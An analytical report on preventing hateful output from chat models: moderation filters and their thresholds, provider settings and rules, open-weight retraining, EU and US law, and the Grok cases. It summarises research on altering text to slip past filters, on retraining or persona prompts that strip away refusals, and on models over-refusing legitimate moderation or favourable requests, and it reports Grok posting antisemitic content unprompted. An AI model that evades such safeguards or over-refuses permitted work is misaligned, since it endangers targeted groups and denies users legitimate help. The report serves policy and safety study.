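Much of what researchers know about built-in resistance comes from open-weight models. Lu and colleagues could locate the assistant character, and Gilg and colleagues could override Gemma's refusals, only because they could read and change the models' internal activity. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the provider's account or on tests that may measure the provider's filters as well as the model. Researchers can also rerun an old open model years later, as Becker and colleagues did, and know that its weights haven't changed.

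Open weights are useful for moderation too. A forum can run a model on its own computers without sending users' private messages to another company, and retrain it on the slang and slurs its moderators see. Llama Guard 3, one of the judges in PersonaHate, is a Llama model that Meta retrained to classify unsafe text. Retraining could also reduce the refusals that Im and colleagues found when they asked models to remove abuse from posts, but this relies on the same freedom to change a model's refusals that worries the ADL.

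Supporters of open release can also argue that hateful text is easy to write, so one more model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single post but much less so for thousands of posts tailored to different readers. Still, withholding a new model would do little to prevent such a campaign while capable older models remain available. The argument for openness is therefore stronger for hate than for biological weapons, where a model might supply knowledge that its user couldn't easily get elsewhere. But people who release an open model should assume that some copies will lose their refusals and that nobody will be able to repair those copies.

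## Filters and settings outside the model

Anyone who runs a chat model, open or closed, can add an external filter to reduce its hateful output without retraining it. How much the filter helps depends on its accuracy and on the settings the application developer chooses.

### How a filter decides

A filter scores text for each category of harm. OpenAI's moderation model returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, including one for hate and one for hateful threats. Each score measures the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not how severe the text is, so a crude insult may score higher than a veiled call for violence. The filter flags a text if a score passes a threshold.

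Researchers usually report three measures of a filter's accuracy:

precision = hateful texts flagged / all texts flagged

recall = hateful texts flagged / all hateful texts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are hateful. With invented but realistic numbers, moving the threshold might have these effects:

| Threshold | Hateful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
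|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 95 | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 2 | 96% | 50% | 66% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 15 more hateful answers but blocks 75 more harmless ones. The lowest and highest thresholds have the same F1, but the lowest would probably suit a children's app better, and the highest a tool for historians.

Precision also depends on how common hate is. If only 100 answers in a million were hateful, the same filter at 0.5 would still catch 80 of them but also flag about 22,000 harmless answers, so fewer than one in 250 flagged answers would be hateful. Nearly half the texts in HateBench's test of filters were hateful, so a filter's precision there will be far higher than in ordinary use.

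Zhang and colleagues faced this trade-off when they chose how many of their six judges had to agree before a text counted as hateful. On 14,385 posts from HateXplain, requiring three votes gave a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 67.8%. Requiring all six raised precision to 85.2%, but recall fell to 30.7%. They required four votes, which gave the best F1.

A threshold that works well overall can still fail badly for one group. Becker and colleagues set each filter's threshold to maximize F1 across all their texts. Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people, but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including a remark by someone glad to be gay. The researchers blame their thresholds, because the problem didn't arise with the original study's results. The filters' reliance on group names probably contributed. Shen and colleagues measured which words most influenced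 three filters, including Perspective and OpenAI's, and "gay" ranked first for all three.

### Recognising hate written by models

Developers trained many of these filters on human writing, so it wasn't obvious they would work on text from chat models. Shen and colleagues tested eight of them on the 7,838 HateBench outputs that weren't refusals. TweetHate, a free classifier trained on tweets, did best, with an F1 of 0.864, followed by OpenAI's moderation model of the time at 0.852. Perspective scored 0.821, and the weakest filter 0.730. All eight did worse on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, where OpenAI's filter scored 0.632.

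Most filters did much worse on text from GPT-4 than from the older GPT-3.5. The F1 score of OpenAI's filter fell from 0.905 to 0.658 and Perspective's from 0.878 to 0.621, though TweetHate's barely changed. Shen and colleagues conclude that filters classify hate from newer models poorly. They point to GPT-4's less natural wording and its tendency to swear in harmless answers.

Perspective's errors on GPT-4's texts were almost entirely false alarms. It passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Together with its F1 score and the numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts, the 46.3% figure implies that it caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts. A product using Perspective would have let through little of GPT-4's hateful content but blocked more than half of its non-hateful answers to these prompts.

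Becker and colleagues found a similar drop for GPT-4 when they repeated the test, but their scores for individual models aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 for hateful text with the F1 for harmless text, while the replication's figures match the F1 for hateful text alone. This probably explains why filters appear to have improved on GPT-3.5, which wrote mostly hateful text, and worsened on OPT, which didn't. Becker and colleagues also describe filters as weaker on GPT-5's output, but GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful text, so the test can't measure how much hateful text from that model a filter would miss.

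OpenAI's newer moderation model and its predecessor both had an F1 of 0.838 on the original texts. The newer model ranked first on the newly generated texts, but another OpenAI model had labelled most of those, and the two models may classify hate in similar ways.

The newer filter did improve slightly at catching hateful text altered to evade it. The researchers used programs that tried to get 120 hateful texts past the filter by changing characters, replacing words or paraphrasing. Most of the programs succeeded less often than they had against the older filter, and the average change in success rate was about 5 percentage points. Even the least successful program got 71% of the texts past the newer filter. In a small sample checked by hand, 80% of that program's altered texts were as hateful as before.

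These tests also show that a threshold can easily distort a result. The original study selected texts that OpenAI's filter scored above 0.055 but counted an attack as successful if the score was below 0.37, so six of the 120 texts would have counted as successful attacks before anyone altered them. When Becker and colleagues drew a new sample using the same threshold throughout, the success rates against OpenAI's filter and TweetHate were about 6 points lower on average.

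Llama Guard 3, Meta's open-weight classifier, is a clear example of how much a filter's accuracy depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues report these F1 scores:

| Test collection | Source of the texts | Llama Guard 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HateBench | Chat models | 85.3% |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | 79.9% |
| Davidson | Twitter | 75.8% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | 55.5% |

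Measuring Hate Speech rates how hateful each text is, and researchers have to choose the rating at which a text counts as hateful. Some of the fall to 55.5% may come from a different definition rather than worse recognition. But Llama Guard missed about a fifth of the hateful texts even on HateBench, the collection where it did best. Its recall was 85% for texts about religion and 73% for texts about sexual orientation.

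More varied training data can help. Zhang and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for Llama Guard 3, on their persona-written texts. Its average F1 across the four collections rose from 70.7% to 78.4%, which is still well short of reliable.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

If filters differ in what they count as hate, the choice of filter determines what a product's users can read. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: Perspective, the OpenAI and Mistral moderation services, and four chat models instructed to classify hate. They built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 group names with fixed hateful, neutral or positive phrases. Every group name was combined with the same phrases, so differences in results between groups could come only from the name.

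The table gives average scores for hateful sentences about two of the groups. The study's text doesn't give a score for Mistral Large on Christians.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | not given |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
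| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

These differences exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the systems use different scales. Perspective measures toxicity, and each system's scores matter only in relation to its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flagged text above about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. Both services' average scores for sentences about Christians were well above their thresholds.

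Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI classifies attacks on unprotected groups as harassment, not hate, and being "woke" isn't a protected characteristic, so a lower score for those sentences may be correct under its policy.

The differences in scores for positive sentences are harder to dismiss. When these sentences contained racial slurs, Claude gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's service gave 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that Mistral's service relies heavily on the group named and OpenAI's on the tone of the sentence. Relying on the group would tend to block reclaimed slurs, while relying on tone would tend to allow friendly praise of a racist organisation.

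Sentences built from templates lack the context and coded language of real posts, so the study can't show how often the systems would disagree in practice. Some of the systems have also changed, such as Mistral's 2024 moderation model, which the company deprecated in March 2026. But developers still have to choose between services with different categories and thresholds, and switching services can change what a product blocks even if its chat model stays the same.

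### What providers offer developers

Providers' current services differ most in what happens if an application developer does nothing.

| Service | Text checked | If the developer changes nothing | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Prompts and answers | The developer receives no scores | The developer, who decides what to block |
| Google's adjustable Gemini filters | Prompts and answers | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | The developer |
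| Microsoft's Azure filters | Prompts and answers | Block hate of medium or high severity | Any customer can change the level, but needs approval to turn them off |
| Mistral's custom guardrails | Prompts | No guardrail applies | The developer |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whatever the developer sends it | Nothing runs | Whoever runs it |

OpenAI's endpoint is free, and developers can also request scores together with a model's answer. The model still generates its answer normally, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. If a product displays the answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, so the user may already have read it.

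OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures the model's accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and equals 1 for a perfect filter. The figure was 0.790 for hate and 0.950 for sexual content, so hate was much harder to classify. These measurements date from the model's release in September 2024 and don't cover newer kinds of text. OpenAI also warns of bias toward certain groups, which it tried to reduce by training the model on template sentences that insulted either a group of people or an object such as a blanket.

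Google offers developers a hate speech filter with three levels of blocking, but leaves it off by default. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the models' "inherent safety" makes additional filters unnecessary for most uses. A developer who accepts the default therefore relies mainly on the model's training to prevent hateful content. The built-in protections that nobody can switch off cover core harms such as endangering children, and Google doesn't list hate speech among those harms.

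Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, by contrast, filters prompts and answers by default when they are rated medium severity or higher. Microsoft rates stereotypes, prejudiced views and slurs quoted in research as low severity, so the default lets them through. It rates dehumanising language and Holocaust denial as medium, and calls for violence against a group as high.

According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, every customer can choose among the three levels. A customer who chose "high" would therefore stop blocking Holocaust denial without needing approval, which Microsoft requires only for turning detection off. The same documentation labels "low" the least restrictive setting, even though it flags the most text, so a developer who trusted the label could choose the opposite of what they wanted. Microsoft also lets developers replace the usual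 settings for a single request, so two users of the same product may not get the same protection.

Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* recommends custom guardrails, which block a request if its score passes the developer's threshold. These guardrails examine only the input, so they can't catch a hateful answer to an innocent-looking prompt. To check answers, developers have to send them to Mistral's separate moderation service and decide what to do with the scores. Both OpenAI and Mistral warn that developers may need to reset custom thresholds when the companies update their moderation models.

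### What filters add, and what they can't repair

A filter is most useful when its mistakes differ from the model's. A persona or a long conversation may weaken a model's refusals, but an output filter can score the finished answer without seeing either. It also keeps working if the developer writes a bad system prompt. An output filter might have stopped many of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, whatever instructions Grok had. Becker and colleagues cite work by Xin and colleagues (2025) suggesting that adversarial prompts succeed less often against a model with filters than against the model alone.

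A filter helps less if it misses the same text as the model. Suppose a model complies with 5% of hateful requests, and its filter performs like Piot and Parapar's classifier, which caught 75% of openly hateful messages but 17% of politely worded ones. If everything the model wrote were openly hateful, hateful text would get through for about 1.3% of requests. If the model refused crude requests and complied only with polite ones, the figure would be about 4.2%.

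Coded and polite hate is therefore the main weakness of this second layer. Becker and colleagues cite SoftHateBench, a test made of hostile arguments that stay within platforms' rules. Many systems that catch explicit hate fail it. They also cite a test in Southeast Asian languages that found persistent failures on slang and implicit hate. Microsoft trained and tested its text filter in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed text but also block more news reports, history lessons and conversations within the targeted groups.

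A filter also can't make a model better at answering or produce an answer that an overcautious model refused to write. OpenAI warns that its filter may flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, and a rebuttal that quotes a hateful claim runs the same risk. When Google's filter blocks an answer, it deletes the text and gives the model no feedback, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The user gets an error, whereas a well-trained model might have explained what was wrong with the hateful claim.

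Filters protect only the products that include them, and someone who downloads an open-weight model to produce propaganda has no reason to add one.

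## Who is responsible for safeguards: providers, application developers and the law

Providers make some of the decisions about what a model should learn to refuse and whether to add a filter, and they publish these decisions as rules for their models. They leave other decisions to application developers, usually through a contract or a model card, the short document that accompanies a released model. The law adds further duties, though legislators wrote much of it with human speakers in mind.

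### Rules that customers can't override

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority. Application developers, users and OpenAI's own system messages can't override a root-level rule. They can override a user-level rule, but only with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

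The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts the rules against hateful content and against praising or aiding violent extremism at root level. The rule against abusing individuals is only at user level. A developer could therefore build a comedy bot that mocks its users' haircuts, but not one that mocks their religion. The distinction depends on which characteristic is attacked, not on how much the words hurt. In OpenAI's examples, the model should write a flatmate advertisement that excludes parents, but should leave out a line excluding white people.

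The exception for education depends on how the model frames the material. For example, when a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful, the model may quote the text if it labels the text as propaganda and explains the harm. Quoting the text with only a note about its date breaks the rule.

Another exception lets the model translate, summarise, classify or reformat text that the user supplies, even if it would normally have to refuse to write it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk, and names content moderation as a legitimate use. But the exception overrides only the policies on "restricted or sensitive content", so it lets the model translate a hateful post for a moderator only if the hate rule is one of those policies. The stated purpose suggests that it should be, but a model trained to treat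 the hate rule as absolute could reasonably refuse.

OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the latest version groups the rules under five values and keeps most of the rules as defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He also noticed that OpenAI now emphasizes privacy and breaches of law more, and physical harm less, as reasons for a root-level rule. Hateful text is legal in some countries and rarely causes physical harm directly, so neither illegality nor physical harm is a perfect reason for a root-level rule against it. Still, such a limited revision gives no reason to think that OpenAI has demoted the hate rule.

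Models are trained to follow root-level rules, but assigning a model a persona or retraining it can still lead it to break even these rules.

### Judgement instead of a fixed rule

Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. The hard constraints don't include a ban on hateful content, so Anthropic trains Claude to weigh the likely harm of a hateful text against the reasons for writing it.

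Application developers, which Anthropic calls operators, can adjust much of Claude's behaviour, but Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude by default to ignore instructions to demean users in ways they wouldn't want. This default protects users, while people outside the conversation, such as members of a group the user wants to insult, depend on Claude's general judgement. Anthropic can also give Claude supplementary guidelines on particular subjects, which it says should never conflict with the constitution.

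Anthropic's strictest published rules on hate apply to customers rather than the model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes clauses of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that forbid promoting discrimination based on protected attributes and giving material support to people or organisations associated with hateful behaviour. Customers who break these terms can lose access. The policy also lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

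xAI has published less about what Grok should refuse. Its January 2025 acceptable use policy mainly told users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the company's guardrails. The system prompts that xAI posts on GitHub do show how it instructs Grok, but the company can rewrite them in minutes, and they left out the lines it blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

A fixed rule is easier to test than a model's judgement, and an application developer can't argue a model out of it with a plausible business reason. Judgement works better when a museum wants the model to play a 1930s propagandist, but it is also easier for a persuasive liar to exploit. No published comparison shows which approach makes models more resistant to hateful requests, because the companies' models differ in too many other ways.

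### How closely models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models follow their own providers' documents. The researchers extracted individual statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and had language models judge whether the answers complied. The judges included models from the same provider, because the researchers reasoned that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own judge. They found compliance gaps of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements.

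That figure covers every kind of behaviour, including tone and warmth, so it isn't a failure rate for the hate rule. A judge from the same family may also miss the same problems as the model it judges, which would make the gaps look smaller than they are.

Some of the gap between the Model Spec and what the models do is deliberate. OpenAI says it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, as a goal. This is reasonable for a company trying to improve its models, but it makes the document a poor guarantee for customers. An application developer can take the root-level ban on hateful content as OpenAI's intention, but still has to check whether the model follows it. OpenAI has released its own set of test scenarios for checking compliance.

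### What providers pass on

Providers leave two main tasks to their customers: controlling how people use the text and adding safeguards around the model. The Model Spec explains the first task. Some violations of OpenAI's usage policies depend on what a person does with the text afterwards, which a model can't detect, so OpenAI deals with them mainly through monitoring and enforcement.

Providers of open-weight models can't monitor downloaded copies, so they rely on licences and advice. Meta states in its Llama 3.1 model card that it did not design the models for use in isolation, and that developers should deploy them within a system with additional guardrails. The Llama licence also incorporates a use policy that forbids promoting harassment or abuse of individuals or groups. Meta could sue a company that openly broke these terms, but it is unlikely to find an anonymous user who did.

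Mistral states in its card for Mistral-7B-Instruct that the model has no moderation mechanisms, and describes it as a quick demonstration of how easily developers can tune the base model. The company invites the community to help make the model respect guardrails. It released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use it for. The model produced more hateful text than any other in the HateBench replication, so Mistral's warning was accurate, and application developers who use the model have to supply nearly all the resistance themselves.

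A warning in a model card allows a competent developer to add a filter or pick another model, but it does not help the people whom the model's output insults, because they never agreed to the licence and have probably never seen the card.

### A customer-service bot posts a slur

Suppose an airline uses a provider's model to build a bot that answers complaints on a social network. A passenger describes an argument at the gate and asks the bot to pass a message to the agent, using a nickname that is an ethnic slur with one letter changed. The bot apologises for the delay and repeats the slur in a public reply.

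The provider had the earliest chance to prevent the model from repeating the slur. It could have included misspelled and embedded slurs in its refusal training, and tested whether the model repeats words that users supply. The model had to recognise that repeating a word in a polite apology can still demean someone, which is harder than refusing to write a tirade. A default filter, if the provider runs one, could also have caught the word, although misspellings can get hateful text past filters.

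The airline had more chances to prevent this. It chose the model and wrote the system prompt, where it could have told the bot never to repeat names or nicknames from a complaint. It could have checked each reply with an output filter set to a low threshold, since an airline almost never has a legitimate reason to publish borderline text. It could also have sent unusual replies to an employee or moved the conversation into private messages. The airline knew the replies were public, but the model may not have had that information.

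The social network could act only after the reply was posted and someone reported it or a scan found it. The passenger caused the incident on purpose. The airline could block the passenger's account, but it can't expect everyone to behave well toward a bot.

Different facts would shift the blame. If the airline had told the bot to match each customer's tone, it would have created much of the problem. If it had retrained the model on old chat logs and never tested the result, it might have removed the provider's built-in refusal. But if the bot had produced a plainly spelled slur in reply to an ordinary complaint, most of the fault would lie with the provider, because nobody buying a model for customer service should have to anticipate that.

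Courts are unlikely to let a company blame its chatbot for what it tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The case concerned negligence over a refund, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a business to disown its chatbot's insults.

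### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI by type of model and use, and it has no general rule against hateful output. It bans some practices, including, as of this month, "nudification" tools that undress people in photographs, but it does not ban generating hateful text. The duties that could apply to a chatbot depend on who is involved.

| Who | Main duties under EU law | Does hateful text trigger them? |
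|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | No |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents | Only if hateful output counts as a systemic risk |
| Company running an ordinary customer-service bot | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | No |
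| Very large online platform | Assessing and reducing risks from its service, under the Digital Services Act | Yes, especially if the text is illegal |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 7.2 × 10²³, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. This model produced hateful text for a larger share of PersonaHate's prompts than any other, yet the Act's safety duties don't automatically apply to it. The threshold selects for capability, and small models with little safety training are often the ones that write hate most readily.

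Even for the largest models, it is unclear whether hateful content counts as a systemic risk under the Act. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Writing insults doesn't require advanced capabilities, so a provider could argue that hate falls outside the definition. But the Act's preamble mentions the spread of illegal or discriminatory content when it describes systemic risks. An advanced model could also tailor propaganda to thousands of readers in a way that a weak one can't.

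In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that providers can sign voluntarily to show compliance. Signatories must treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hateful and radicalising content is in a longer list of risks that signatories must consider. A signatory must therefore examine this risk but may conclude that its model doesn't pose it at a systemic scale. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these lists.

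Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act, a company that alters someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself, with duties limited to its changes, if the alteration used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama-3.1-8B, that threshold would be about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens, which is more than enough to remove its refusals, takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 500,000th of the threshold.

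Someone could therefore turn the model into a tool for propaganda while using far less compute than the threshold. The Commission chose the threshold to spare the many businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, and it works well for that. But compute measures how much someone changed a model, and a very small change can destroy its resistance to hateful content.

The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and can hold its maker liable for damage without proof of fault. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so an insult alone would not qualify.

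### Chatbots inside large platforms

The Digital Services Act of 2022 applies to online services that carry other people's content and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks from their services and "related systems", including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also assess the risks before launching a feature likely to affect them critically. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

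A chatbot built into such a platform seems to fall within these duties. But platforms define the scope of their own assessments, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. Based on the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, she concluded that each of Grok's three variants was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it.

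The law is harder to apply to chatbots that run outside a social network, because the company's own model writes the text that users ask for. The Commission has still designated ChatGPT as large enough for the extra rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce risks across the service, though this doesn't make every hateful answer a violation.

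The Digital Services Act also exempts hosts from liability for illegal content they store for users, as long as they don't know about it and remove it promptly once they do. Because the exemption covers information provided by a user, it is a weak defence when Grok posts a reply on X, where the same company owns the platform and the model that wrote the text. The social network in the airline example could rely on it more safely, because another company's bot wrote the post.

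### Hate speech and Holocaust denial laws

Whether a text is illegal depends mostly on national law. The EU's 2008 Framework Decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It doesn't list sex, sexual orientation or disability, although many countries protect them in their own laws. OpenAI's hate rule protects more groups and also covers mere insults.

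Holocaust denial is a separate crime in several countries. Germany punishes public denial with up to five years in prison if it is likely to disturb the public peace. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 makes it an offence to contest the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal tried, with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. The public @grok account is a much greater legal risk than the same model in a private app, because a bot that denies the Holocaust on a social network is making a public statement, while a chatbot that does so in a private conversation generally isn't.

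Prosecutors then have to find someone to charge. The Framework Decision concerns intentional conduct, and a program can't form a criminal intention. It also requires countries to hold a company liable when poor supervision allowed a person under its authority to commit the offence, but a chatbot isn't a person. A developer who instructs a bot to deny the Holocaust is an easy case, but a company whose bot did so against its wishes is much harder to convict, at least for the first such post. If the company knows about the problem and leaves the bot running, intent becomes easier to prove.

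Discrimination law may be more useful in the airline example. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality covers access to goods and services and defines harassment by its purpose *or effect*. So if a bot used a racial slur against a customer, a court might not need to find that anyone at the airline meant to insult them. The customer would normally bring the claim against the airline, not the model's provider.

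### The United States

The First Amendment protects most hateful speech from government punishment. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. True threats are also unprotected. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court confirmed that the First Amendment has no general exception for speech that demeans people because of race, religion or similar characteristics. A law ordering providers to make their models refuse all hateful content would very probably be unconstitutional.

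Text written by a model may not count as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But a law against hateful output would also restrict the people who want to write or read it, and their rights don't depend on whether the model has rights. The company's decision to train its model to refuse is probably protected too, since the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

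Websites usually defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. But the law defines an information provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a company whose model composes a sentence seems to fit that definition. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that the protection might not cover AI-generated content. A company could reply that the user's prompt created the text, an argument that is most convincing when the model only repeats or translates what the user supplied.

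The debate over Section 230 has limited importance for hateful content, because losing immunity only exposes a company to claims that already exist, and American law offers few for insults to a whole group. A chatbot that falsely accused a named person of a crime could lead to a defamation suit, and one that helped someone threaten a neighbour might create other liability. A general tirade against that neighbour's religion would usually create none. In the United States, the pressure to prevent hateful output therefore comes mainly from customers, advertisers, app stores and employees.

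### European and French proceedings over Grok

Grok is the main test of these laws so far, though mostly over sexualised images rather than hateful content. The Commission's investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December 2026. It followed X users' use of Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 to produce sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of children by the count Vergnolle cites. She argues that if regulators can't enforce the law against such clearly illegal material, they will struggle with more contested kinds of harm. Hateful content is a good example, because regulators would first have to show that a post was illegal or that it contributed to a wider risk.

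The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 concerned deceptive use of the platform's blue checkmarks, among other breaches, and not Grok's output. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department has applied to support the company, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. If the court annulled the fine on broad grounds, the ruling could also weaken a later decision about Grok.

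The French case is more relevant to hate. Police searched X's Paris office on February 3, 2026, in an investigation that covered Holocaust denial posted by Grok as well as sexualised images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20. In May, the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

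The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, and the companies X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation. This is a step toward a possible trial, not a finding of guilt. Musk had called the original inquiry, into alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, politically motivated. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, called in late August, in a forthcoming book, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

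Prosecutors can identify suspects without first deciding whether the provider, the application developer or the platform was at fault, because X and xAI belong to the same group. They still have to prove that a person or company is criminally responsible for what Grok wrote. A conviction over the Holocaust denial would give other companies their clearest guidance yet on responsibility for hateful output, but a judgment based only on sexual images would leave that question largely unanswered.

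xAI has also tried to place responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued one whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to create illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Such a lawsuit may deter some people, and a user who sets out to break the law deserves part of the blame. It would be a strange response to the posts of July 2025, though, since some of them contained Nazi references that no user had asked for.

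### Who should carry the burden

The first argument for making providers responsible for safeguards is that they are better able to build them. A provider can change the weights and test a model on thousands of hateful requests, which benefits every product built on the model. An airline that builds on the model probably employs nobody who knows how to choose a filter's threshold, and it would be wasteful for 10,000 businesses to solve the same problem separately.

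Simple arithmetic shows how far this argument goes. Let *F* be the cost of building a safeguard into the model once, and *n* the number of products that use it. A uniform safeguard will make mistakes in some products, such as refusing to help with a history lesson, and *m* is the average cost of those mistakes per product. Let *f* be the average cost per product if each developer builds its own safeguard, including any mistakes. Leaving the job to the provider is cheaper when

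*F*/*n* + *m* < *f*

With enough products, *F*/*n* becomes negligible, leaving only *m* and *f* to compare. For a flagrant request to dehumanise an ethnic group, *m* is tiny because hardly any legitimate product needs the text. For quoted slurs, satire and a novelist's villains, *m* can be large, and the provider's scale does not reduce it.

The main argument for placing the burden on application developers is that they know the context in which a model is used. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation, what will happen to the text, or what other safeguards exist. A developer knows whether it is building a tutor for children or an archive tool for historians, and the same quotation from a Nazi newspaper could be unsuitable for the tutor and essential to the archive tool.

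But a developer who knows the context may still lack the means or the will to act on it. A small business may know who its customers are and not know that its model repeats misspelled slurs. And some developers want the hateful output, as Gab did when it built a chatbot to play Hitler. Rules that rely on the application developer fail in those cases, unless the provider has trained limits into the model that the developer can't remove or is willing to cut off the account.

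Competition doesn't solve this either. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business to others. But a developer whose customers enjoy hateful content faces no comparable pressure to restrict it, because the people it harms are usually not the ones paying.

A large provider can also have the capacity for safety work and not use it. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. This weakens the assumption that large providers will take care of safety because they can, but it is more a reason to give them a legal duty than to excuse them from one.

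It is harder to say how strict that duty should be. If a provider had to pay for every hateful sentence its model wrote, it would be safest refusing anything that mentioned a vulnerable group. Some models already came close to this in PersonaHate, where they refused most requests for favourable views, and some of the harm fell on the groups the refusals were meant to protect. A duty to test the model, publish the results and fix known failures would create less pressure to over-refuse, and would be easier to check than a promise about every output.

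For commercial models, the better argument is for dividing responsibility by type of content. Providers should be responsible for preventing flagrant hate, even when an application developer's instructions call for it, because a uniform rule against it does little damage and some developers can't be trusted. Application developers should be responsible for content whose acceptability depends on audience and purpose, and for any safeguards they break by retraining the model. They can do this only if providers tell them what the model fails at, in enough detail to choose a filter or a different model.

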